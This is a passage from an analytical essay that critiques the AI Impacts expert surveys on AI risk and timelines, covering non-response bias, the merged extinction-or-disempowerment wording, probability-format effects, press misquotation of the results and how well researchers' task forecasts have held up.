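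The matching medians are also weaker evidence of similar views than they seem. People tend to give round numbers, and about 20% of all respondents gave an answer of at least 5% but below 10%. Two groups can therefore both have a median of 5% even if one is considerably more worried. The median would be 5% in a group where 51% of people answered 5% or more, and it could also be 5% in a group where 65% did.

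Comparing the whole range of answers would be more informative, but the published figures contain an error. In a table in the journal article, Grace and colleagues report that 34% of people who had thought little about the subject put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, compared with 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about it. Together the two groups would account for about 1,000 worried respondents, nearly everyone in the survey who gave 10% or more. That would leave only about 3% of the people who had thought "a moderate amount" worried, which makes no sense for a group in the middle. The 34% figure would fit well with AI Impacts' argument, but it is hard to rely on until someone corrects the table.

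### Other surveys of AI researchers

The closest comparison is the survey Anderljung had worked on, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They contacted 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 (20%) responded, nearly all of them in 2019. This is close to the 21% response rate of the 2016 ESPAI. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, and their published work was less influential.

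Yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in Zhang and colleagues' survey was 2%, compared with 5% in every ESPAI wave up to 2023. The two projects drew on the same conferences and had similar response rates, so non-response isn't an obvious explanation for the difference. Zhang and colleagues asked most people about a less demanding milestone, machines that outperform the typical paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and a weaker machine may seem less dangerous. Chance may also play a part, because their figure comes from 373 people. AI Impacts, to its credit, mentions the 2% in its summary of the 2022 results, and anyone who quotes 5% as the settled opinion of the field should mention it too.

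In its FAQ, AI Impacts prefers to compare the 2023 ESPAI with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%. According to AI Impacts, that team also chose its survey population in a way outsiders can't check, excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys, and reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. If so, the ESPAI is clearly the better survey. But having less bias than a survey with a 4% response rate is a low standard, and the comparison doesn't show how much bias remains in the ESPAI.

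Field (2025) recruited less carefully for a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailing 1,090 people and receiving 111 responses, a rate of 10%. Most of the people contacted were NeurIPS authors, but Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections and the AI safety researchers in a fellowship program in Cambridge. As a result, safety researchers made up 9% of the respondents. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, they averaged 1.6, against 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. AI Impacts avoids skewing its sample in this way by drawing only from author lists.

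In Field's survey, industry respondents were somewhat more skeptical of catastrophic risk than academics. If that is true of industry researchers generally, their low participation in the 2023 ESPAI would have biased its risk estimates upward. But Field had only 18 industry respondents, and the gap between 3.3 and 3.6 is small.

### A test nobody has run

lilly suggested a different design for future waves: contact a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and pay them more, perhaps $100 each. At $50 per person, the 2023 wave cost up to about $139,000 in payments alone. If the higher payment doubled the response rate to 30%, lilly's version would cost $120,000 and leave much less room for bias. Christiano agreed that a smaller sample with larger payments could be a good way to measure the effect of non-response.

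Grace replied that the team had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Grace gave no figures in the exchange, and the journal article's account of the 2023 pilot covers only the $50 offer. Very large rewards may make an unsolicited email look like a scam, but a small trial could also produce such a result by chance.

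AI Impacts now lists non-response bias in its FAQ as one of the survey's three most serious limitations. It says it could do more to estimate the bias, for example by paying some respondents much more than $50, but has not yet done so.

The test could be small. AI Impacts could pick 500 non-respondents at random, offer each of them $200 to answer a single question about extremely bad outcomes, and follow up by phone or through colleagues. If half of them answered, the payments would total $50,000, and the share giving such outcomes a chance of at least 10% would have a margin of error of about six points. That would be enough to distinguish 38% from the 23% that a twofold selection effect implies. The test would miss the most determined refusers, but it would provide actual answers from some non-respondents in place of the two existing sets of guesses about them.

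## The extinction questions

AI Impacts has asked about catastrophe in four wordings, and none of them is about extinction alone. News reports nevertheless often say the ESPAI found that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction.

### How the wording changed

In 2016 the survey had only one question about catastrophe, in which respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI. The questionnaire gives human extinction as an example of the worst outcome, "extremely bad". The example suggests how bad that outcome is meant to be, but a respondent could also have counted a permanent worldwide dictatorship under it.

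AI Impacts kept this question in 2022 and gave some respondents one of two new ones. The first asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause the same outcome. In 2023 the group added a third, which adds "within the next 100 years" to the first.

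| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 2016 | at most 352 | 5% | 9% | – |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | – | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | 50% |
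| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |

Grace and colleagues chart the means for the three direct questions but don't give the numbers. They also describe the 2023 shares both as people who gave "at least" 10% and as people who gave more than 10%. The first description must be right, because a group's median can't be 10% if 51% of its members gave more than 10%.

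At least one press account in January 2024 presented the 2022 questions as a response to criticism of the 2016 survey. The questions did address an obvious objection, but AI Impacts' several explanations for them don't mention critics, and nothing it has written shows that a critic prompted them. In the August 2022 announcement, Grace wrote that the new questions "seemed too interesting not to add". On its results page, AI Impacts says it wanted to clarify what participants meant by "extremely bad". Grace wrote in March 2023 that readers might wonder whether that answer covered many scenarios milder than extinction, and that the team added the questions "to check".

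The 100-year limit is a similar case. In spring 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the media, complained in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* that the extinction question had no time frame. AI Impacts added a question with one that October. It says it used the variants to learn how much wording matters and which scenarios worry people, and it doesn't mention the complaint.

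### What the new questions showed

Grace concluded from the 2022 medians that much of the probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was for disasters on the scale of extinction. This is a reasonable inference, because if most respondents had been thinking of something milder, they should have given clearly lower answers when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, and they did not. In 2023 the answers to the direct questions were higher, with 47% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment at any time, compared with 38% who gave at least that chance to an extremely bad outcome.

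That order is odd, because "extremely bad" would seem to include everything in the direct question and more. The format may explain it. The direct questions put a single disaster in front of the respondent, while the older question lists four other outcomes that compete for the same 100%. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that some people may think severe disempowerment would be good. (The reader had misread which questions were under discussion, but the idea fits this pair.)

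In both waves, the question about losing control had a median twice as high as the general question's. This is also odd, because the question covers only one way AI could cause the outcome, and that can't be more likely than AI causing it in any way. Grace (2022) called this weird when she announced the first results. The results page offers two explanations: chance, since different people answered each question, and the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one.

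The median doubles from 5% on the general question to 10% on the narrower one mostly because respondents favor round numbers. They tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely anything in between, so the median jumps when the share answering at least 10% passes one half. In 2023 that share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the narrower one, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten between groups this large. In 2022 the share was exactly half for the narrower question, so a single different answer could have lowered the median.

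The same arithmetic weakens one of AI Impacts' favorite arguments. In its FAQ, AI Impacts calls the 5% finding "robust across question variants" because every version had a median of 5% or 10%. But the median for the five-outcome question stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023 while the mean fell by about a third. The shares better show how much the wording matters, and in 2023 they ranged from 38% to 51%.

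### "Half of AI researchers"

The 2022 question about losing control is the source of one of the most repeated claims about AI risk. In their March 2023 New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash. They wrote that over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had been asked about future AI, and that half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment.

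The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* reports that the journalist Kara Swisher had objected to the figure weeks earlier in an interview with Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. She told him it came from a single question with around 150 responses, and he replied, "Don't trust one survey." Harris and Raskin later cited the survey three times in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk they released as a video that April.

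The claim lost its qualifications as it spread. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) quotes a version from Harris's website and another by the physicist Max Tegmark in Time. Both versions refer to "half of AI researchers" without saying that these were survey respondents, and both mention only extinction.

Sundin's main objection is that only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted answered the question, which Sundin describes as a 4% response rate. Of those 162, 81 gave a probability of at least 10%. Weiss-Blatt credits the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell with pointing out the same number, and calls it a stretch to present the views of 81 people as those of half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members.

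The 4% figure is wrong because it counts everyone who never saw the question as having refused to answer it. Asking a random subset of the respondents makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. With 162 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a fair summary would have been between 42% and 58% of people like these respondents.

Random assignment can't account for the views of the 83% who never took the survey, and it works only among people who reach the question. AI Impacts says the direct questions come at the end of the survey, and in 2022 more than a quarter of those who started didn't finish. The assignment also wasn't fully random that year, because people who had taken earlier surveys were given the same questions again. AI Impacts doesn't say how many people this affected.

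AI Impacts' FAQ denies that only a handful of people responded, saying that 97% of respondents answered the five-outcome question and 95% answered one of the three direct ones. Those figures are correct for 2023, but the critics were writing about 2022, when 311 of the 738 respondents (42%) answered a direct question. Sundin and Weiss-Blatt had the numbers right, though they drew the wrong conclusion from them. A reader of the FAQ could easily think they had miscounted.

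In 2023 AI Impacts asked nearly everyone a direct question about extinction, which raised the number of answers from 311 to 2,637. It hasn't explained why it made this change. The change settled the dispute about sample size, since 51% of the 661 people who answered the question about losing control gave a probability of at least 10%.

Sundin's other objection, that Harris and his colleagues chose the version with the highest median, has held up better. The other direct question had a median half as large. But the choice mattered less than it seems, because 48% of the 559 people who answered the five-outcome question in 2022 also gave at least 10%. Harris and his colleagues could have cited that figure and made nearly the same point with more than three times as many respondents. The choice mattered more in 2023, when the share was about half or closer to two fifths, depending on the question.

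Sundin also notes that respondents gave substantial probability to good outcomes. In 2022, 50 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance, but 110 gave an extremely good one at least that much, so the same data could have supported an optimistic headline.

The essay's plainest error is describing the respondents as the researchers "behind" the leading companies, when the sample consisted of people who had published papers at two academic conferences. Yet AI Impacts includes the essay in its list of notable citations of the 2022 survey without commenting on its accuracy.

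### Extinction and disempowerment

The direct questions join two outcomes with "or": human extinction and humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. In the second, people survive, but the machines in control could treat them badly or keep them comfortable. The word "similarly" means that the loss must be comparable to extinction, but respondents have to decide for themselves what would qualify. Weiss-Blatt put "disempowerment of the human species" first on a list of vague phrases in the questions.

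AI Impacts concedes much of this. In its FAQ, the group lists uncertainty about what experts have in mind as one of the survey's three most serious limitations. It asked about more than extinction because it was interested in all outcomes that would effectively end humanity, "rather than just those where literally every homo sapiens is dead". It accepts that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low. Some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction. If the fraction is low, the group says, summarizing the results as a risk of extinction "can be misleading".

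The group's summaries only partly follow this advice. In the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 waves, published in the same month as the FAQ, Grace and colleagues give the full phrase in the summary of results. The abstract refers to "outcomes as bad as human extinction", which fairly describes the direct questions but is too strong for "extremely bad". The section reporting the direct questions is titled "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", although none of them can measure that likelihood. The discussion of limitations covers participation, the change in sample and the difficulty of forecasting, but not the merging of the two outcomes.

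The 2022 results page has the same problem, since it labels the two direct questions "Extinction from AI" and "Extinction from human failure to control AI". In the announcement, Grace used "x-risk" (short for existential risk) for one question and "human extinction" for the other, and a reader complained that these were two names for the same combined outcome.

With labels like these, it isn't surprising that journalists shortened the result further. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* is typical of the January 2024 coverage. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes that month's headlines as variations on this theme. A reporter for IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) asked Grace whether the 5% human extinction figure was good or bad news. The article quotes Grace as answering that it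 was "totally bad news", with no correction of the description.

AI Impacts combined the two outcomes because it considers them about equally bad, and the merging matters less to readers who agree. But the ESPAI's 5% can't be compared with an estimate of the chance that an asteroid or a pandemic will kill everyone, because the 5% also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute allows a rough comparison with estimates for extinction alone. In it, experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated various risks to humanity. Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. The closest ESPAI question, with its 100-year limit, had a median of 5% for extinction and disempowerment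 together. However, the experts' 3% has a confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%, and they were a different kind of group from ESPAI's respondents. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Based on this comparison, literal extinction could make up a small part of the 5% or nearly all of it.

AI Impacts could find this out by adding one more variant of the question. In 2023 it gave the general question to about twice as many people as each of the other two questions. Half of those 1,321 people could have received a version that ended at "human extinction", leaving about 660 for each wording. AI Impacts could do better by asking each person for two probabilities, one for extinction and one for permanent disempowerment in which people survive. The sum could then be compared with answers from earlier waves.

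Other researchers have started to use the merged wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard, uses the ESPAI's general question word for word to measure the "probability of AI existential risk". That label is more accurate than "extinction", but anyone who quotes the study's results will repeat the same ambiguity.

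### Whether 5% means 5%

The most radical objection is that respondents who write "5%" may not think the chance is close to 1 in 20. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is conceivable but extremely unlikely has to express that as a number, and a box marked with a percent sign may lead them to pick one between 1 and 99.

The evidence comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. They asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause. The median answer was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the answer in the form "1 in X". The median chance of extinction was now about 1 in 15 million. *A major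 flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* calculates this as a 750,000-fold difference from the first survey's 5%.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. Readers of the EA Forum post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed. One thought the format alone explained the effect, because people meet percentages in elections and odds in lotteries. Another suspected the examples, and proposed a test in which some people would see rare events expressed as percentages and others would see common events expressed as odds, such as a 1-in-2 chance of tails. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities.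 The first reader pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large, since one a hundred times weaker than the public's would turn 5% into about 1 in 150,000.

The lower answer, 1 in 15 million, isn't obviously the better one. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. At that rate, humans would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out by 2100, even without nuclear weapons or AI. That is more than a thousand times higher than the lower answer. People who had just read about lightning strikes may have been looking for a number that sounded much rarer. The experiment shows that the public had no stable number to report, but it gives no reason to replace one figure with the other.

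AI Impacts offers four arguments against applying this to its own respondents. The first is that people with a tiny probability in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, and it is "hard to see how you would get to 5%". But the college graduates gave a median of 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other, so some process other than rounding must be able to produce such a jump. In AI Impacts' favor, a quarter of respondents in 2022 put an extremely bad outcome at 0%, which suggests that people who wanted to dismiss the risk knew how to do so.

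AI Impacts' second argument is stronger. Many respondents gave answers such as 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them were failed attempts to write a minuscule number. This supports the finding that a substantial minority is worried, but it does less to support the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, including about 20% who gave it less than 10%. If more than two fifths of that 20% used "5%" to mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out", the share who really believed the chance was at least 5% would be below half, and the median would be below 5%.

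The third argument is that researchers have seen the effect only once, and that nobody knows whether the low answers are more reliable. Both points are fair, but the first is only weakly reassuring because hardly anyone has looked for the effect again.

Finally, AI Impacts argues that if reflection led people to low numbers, those who had thought more about the subject should give lower probabilities. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher ones. But this comparison is between different people, and those who find the danger plausible have more reason to think about it. The examples in the experiment also gave people practice with very small probabilities, which reading about AI doesn't provide.

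Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers' quantitative training may make them less susceptible to such effects. That is plausible, but the researchers' dates for HLMI differed by 17 years depending on whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities, so training evidently doesn't protect them from every effect of this kind.

Some critics doubt the numbers because of how researchers behave. The EA Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* observed that the public conversation among machine-learning researchers seems far too relaxed for a field where half the members see a 10% chance of catastrophe. A commenter replied that the mistake might be treating survey answers as people's considered beliefs.

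Questions that didn't ask for probabilities offer a partial check, and the answers are mixed. In 2023, 54% of respondents said that computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" points to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". These answers are consistent with researchers taking the risk seriously without having a particular probability in mind.

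### An experiment on AI researchers

AI Impacts could settle most of the argument by repeating the public experiment with its own respondents and testing the two changes separately. It would divide the people who receive the general question into four groups. Two would answer in percent and two in the form "1 in X", and one group in each pair would first see examples of rare events. If 1,321 people answered, as in 2023, each group would have about 330 members, enough to estimate the share giving at least 1 in 20 to within about five percentage points. A fifth group could see common events expressed as odds, to test whether any list of examples shifts answers towards the probabilities it shows.

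If the share of respondents giving a chance of at least 1 in 20 stayed near 58% or even 45% in every group, the objection would fail. If the share fell sharply in the groups answering in odds, AI Impacts would still need to know which answer people stand by. The software could convert each answer to the other format and show it to the respondent, so that someone who wrote "5%" would read "1 in 20, about the chance of guessing a number from 1 to 20", and someone who wrote "1 in 50,000" would read "0.002%". Respondents could then change their answers, and the revised answers would be a better record of their beliefs than the original ones in either format.

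The Forecasting Research Institute may produce related evidence sooner, because the framing experiments on its expert panel also test the way it collects answers.

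## Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

A respondent who answers 5% and means it may still be wrong, because building AI systems and predicting what they will do are different skills. AI Impacts accepts this. In the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 waves, Grace and colleagues describe their participants as "AI experts, not forecasting experts" and note that specialists in other fields have often predicted badly. The dispute is about what the answers can still be used for.

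### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the objection most forcefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't mind extinction forecasts as an academic activity but think governments should not act on them. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by deriving it from a trusted model, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts. Extinction from AI has no similar past events, and nobody has a reliable model of technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

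Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show that someone is skilled at forecasting rare catastrophes. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster exaggerates rare dangers, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect this with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

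Those numbers are so large partly because the example includes ordinary events, on which the two forecasters agree. Exaggeration is easier to detect when only rare events are counted. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers, about three should happen, and the chance that none would is only 5%. But nobody can assemble 300 events resembling the loss of control over AI, so the argument still holds for that risk.

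They mention the AI Impacts survey by name and doubt that averaging helps. Suppose each answer misses the truth by an error b that all respondents share, plus a personal error with standard deviation σ. The average of n answers then has

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

The second term is nearly zero for the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023, but adding respondents does not reduce the shared error, b. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this error leans toward alarm, because believing that AI can change the world is a reason to become an AI researcher. They conclude that aggregate numbers from surveys of researchers are "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers".

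Sarma and colleagues raise a similar problem for dates in their RAND review. Because human-level AI hasn't arrived, researchers have no track record of resolved forecasts about it. The review also describes a "moving horizon", a tendency to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the forecast is made, though the evidence for it is limited. The ESPAI's HLMI dates don't follow that pattern, since the predicted wait shrank from 45 years to 38 and then 24.

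Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, which are neither unique nor rare. Both sides should therefore accept the survey's forecasts for narrow tasks as a test of whether researchers can forecast AI.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 answers for all 32 narrow tasks, and AI Impacts published the result on its own site. In the survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year. So Levermore compared the chances researchers had given for five and a half years with the tasks AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey.

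The chances came from the median answers to the fixed-probabilities form. Where 5.5 years fell between two answers, Levermore used the lower probability, so a task with a 10% chance at 5 years and 50% at 10 counted as 10%. The measure of accuracy was the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/32) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability for a task, and oᵢ is 1 if AI had done it and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

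| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' median answers | 0.21 |
| The same answers with every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both) |
| The same answers with every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| The same answers shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore counted 10 of the 32 tasks as done by AI, and the researchers had expected about 9. Levermore concluded that the researchers had forecast fairly well and that readers should trust their other forecasts slightly more.

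The researchers' forecast of the total was close, but they were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.216, and the researchers scored 0.213. Levermore worried that rounding down had treated them unfairly, but drawing straight lines between their answers also gives 0.216. The shuffled score of 0.31 makes their ordering look better than it was, because it came from a single shuffle and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

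Readers disputed several verdicts. Levermore reversed two, deciding that AI had not beaten the best human players at StarCraft and that it could explain its moves in computer games. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. People also disagreed about a task that requires the system to write a sorting program from a description and a few examples. Such programs were in language models' training data, and some people considered that cheating while others did not. Levermore estimated that between 7 and 15 tasks had been completed.

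The word "feasible" causes much of this trouble. One reader suggested that AI could probably have mastered Angry Birds if any leading lab had tried, in which case the researchers' forecast was correct but was scored as wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in their survey by asking when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which an outsider can check.

### The same tasks in 2022

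Alexander graded the 2016 answers with the help of judges and also found them impressive. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one, Angry Birds, had fallen outside the researchers' own 90% range.

The 2022 answers changed Alexander's mind. AI Impacts had asked about the same tasks again, including some that AI had already done. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. The judges thought that ChatGPT, released a few months after that survey closed, completed five more tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The correlation between the predicted and actual order in which AI completed the tasks was only 0.1 to 0.2.

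Alexander counted nine milestones from the 2022 survey that were reached earlier than forecast and none that were reached later. This makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because the earliest median date for any task was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too optimistic in 2023. The tasks AI could already do when the survey was taken are better evidence, because a respondent who followed the area should have answered "now".

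Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever year they are asked. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because its standard wait for medium problems happened to end around the time ChatGPT appeared. Between 2016 and 2022, the median task's forecast date moved three years later, halfway between the six years expected if the wait had stayed the same and no change if the date had.

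Even so, Alexander doesn't recommend discarding the forecasts. A weak correlation is better than none, and readers who hear only that nobody knows tend to assume whichever date they prefer.

### The 2023 forecasts and what happened

By December 2026, some of the 2023 forecasts had also proved right or wrong. Two of the dates below are approximate because Grace and colleagues show most task dates only as points on charts.

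| Milestone | 50% date in the 2023 wave | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments | 2028 or earlier | Feasible |
| Download and fine-tune a language model | 2028 or earlier | Feasible |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | About 2050 | Feasible, more than 20 years early |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | Somewhat before 2047 | Depends on the reading |

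The two software forecasts were reasonable, though the predicted dates were a little late. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Both milestones are tasks of roughly that length, and the agents of 2026 are stronger.

The approximate date for the mathematics problem comes from three clues in the journal article. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel within ten years, or by 2033. They expected it to solve a long-standing mathematics problem about 20 years after the novel. In a chart that appears to list milestones by date, the problem comes just after HLMI, which is at 2047.

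The question requires a solution to one famous open problem "without more input from humans". On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many optimization problems. On December 2, Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Whether AI can yet write a novel "good enough" for the bestseller list is a matter of taste, so only one of the two milestones behind the 20-year gap can be clearly judged.

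The theorem milestone is harder to judge because AI must think of the theorems as well as prove them, and in both cases people had posed the question long before.

Researchers were slow to revise their forecasts about mathematics even as they revised others. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities form, the average expected wait for AI to write a bestselling novel fell by about six years between 2022 and 2023, after discounting extreme answers. The expected wait for AI to prove publishable theorems did not change, although the margin of error was about seven years either way. ChatGPT had shown respondents that machines could write, but apparently few of them took this as evidence about when machines could prove theorems. Specialists were also divided in a 2025 panel that Sarma and colleagues cite, in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium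 Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less.

This was a large miss, but it should count as one miss because whatever made AI good at proving one kind of theorem made it good at others, so AI was likely to reach the mathematics milestones at about the same time. A 50% date near 2050 also allows some chance of success by 2026. In 2016, when the median 50% date for publishable theorems was 2066, the median respondent still gave a 10% chance by 2026.

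### What the misses imply for HLMI

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score forecasts of when it will. The 2023 survey's forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so another year without it would fit that forecast well.

A wrong forecast for one task does not necessarily make the HLMI forecast wrong, because the date of HLMI depends on the slowest task. Early success in mathematics brings HLMI closer only if mathematics would otherwise have delayed it, or if that success speeds up work on the remaining tasks. Respondents may have expected mathematics to delay HLMI, since they forecast that the open problem would be solved at about the same time as HLMI. Anyone who shared that view in 2023 now has a reason to expect HLMI sooner.

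Levermore's scoring, by contrast, found that by early 2023 AI had moved faster than researchers expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in games and robotics. If that pattern persists, physical work could delay HLMI long after AI can do mathematics. The 2023 respondents put only six tasks more than ten years away, and one of them was installing the wiring in a house. The record on tasks is therefore a reason to widen the range around 2047, but it doesn't show whether the date should be earlier or later.

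### AI Impacts' defense of asking

In its FAQ, AI Impacts lists the inconsistency and unreliability of experts' predictions first among the survey's serious limitations. It calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and says people should usually respond to them with urgent, more careful analysis, not act on the exact numbers. It gives two reasons for collecting the forecasts anyway.

One defense of the survey is that it disproves a common claim, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would reassure the public if it were true. This defense holds even if every forecast is wrong, because it requires only that researchers reported their beliefs honestly. It does depend on who answered, but even if worried researchers were much more likely to respond, they would still be a sizable minority of the field.

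Narayanan and Kapoor hardly dispute this use. They write "so be it" if estimates serve only to signal that some experts consider the risk significant, though they would prefer a plain statement without numbers. They object when a government puts the number into a cost-benefit calculation, where a 1% chance of losing billions of lives could justify almost any restriction. The FAQ's advice against acting on exact numbers also rules out such a calculation, so the two sides are closer here than the essay's title suggests.

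AI Impacts also argues that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is guessing how large its benefits and harms will be. The group says the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones.

The first half of that argument is hard to deny, and it also applies to the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay asked how they could know that if such forecasts are worthless. Their better answer is to choose policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader replied, fairly, that policies should also work if the risk is high.

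The survey can't test the claim that researchers' guesses are better than officials', because nobody asked officials the same questions. Researchers can be compared with practiced forecasters, and neither group comes out ahead. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post on the 2022 forecasting tournament, gives 2060 as the superforecasters' date for a 50% chance of advanced AI. The 2022 ESPAI gave the same year for HLMI, which is defined differently from advanced AI.

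The forecasting site Metaculus, which scores its users, has a better-documented record. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 numerical ones. The site's forecasts beat naive baselines on both kinds. But its forecast on a longer-range question, the arrival of general AI, has not been stable. The date moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues.

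The survey is still useful as a record of opinion even if its dates are poor forecasts. It shows that researchers expect human-level AI sooner than they used to, that they disagree by decades, and that many take catastrophe seriously. Planners can also use the spread of answers as a set of cases to prepare for, as Sarma and colleagues recommend for forecasts of this kind. A ministry can't use the answers to choose which year to plan for, and with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, they are a poor guide to which jobs or skills machines will take over first.

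### The missing test of forecasting skill

AI Impacts could test whether some respondents forecast better than others, but later waves of the survey have not done so. In 2023 the group added seven tasks and new questions on risk scenarios, the likely traits of AI systems in 2043 and the preferred pace of progress. None of these additions measures forecasting skill or calibration, meaning how often events happen when a person gives them a particular probability. The 2024 changes described in the FAQ don't either.

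The survey includes some old tasks that AI had already done, which accidentally provide something close to a test of the respondents. Someone who predicts that a finished task is still several years away either misread the question or hasn't kept up with that area. AI Impacts could use its existing data to compare the dates these respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with the dates given by respondents who didn't make this mistake. The comparison would need the raw answers, because every fitted gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, which would hide the difference between the two groups.

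A proper test would need questions that resolve soon. Zhang and colleagues asked about milestones within one year as well as five and ten, and AI Impacts could give each respondent two or three one-year questions and score the answers before the next wave. Each person would answer too few to be judged individually, but the group would give thousands of answers. AI Impacts could then check how often events happen when researchers say 10% or 50%, and whether people in industry, or people who have thought longer about the subject, forecast better. Good results on one-year questions would be modest evidence for a date such as 2047, and weaker evidence for the extinction answers, because nothing that resolves within a year resembles extinction.

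## Funding, affiliations and publication

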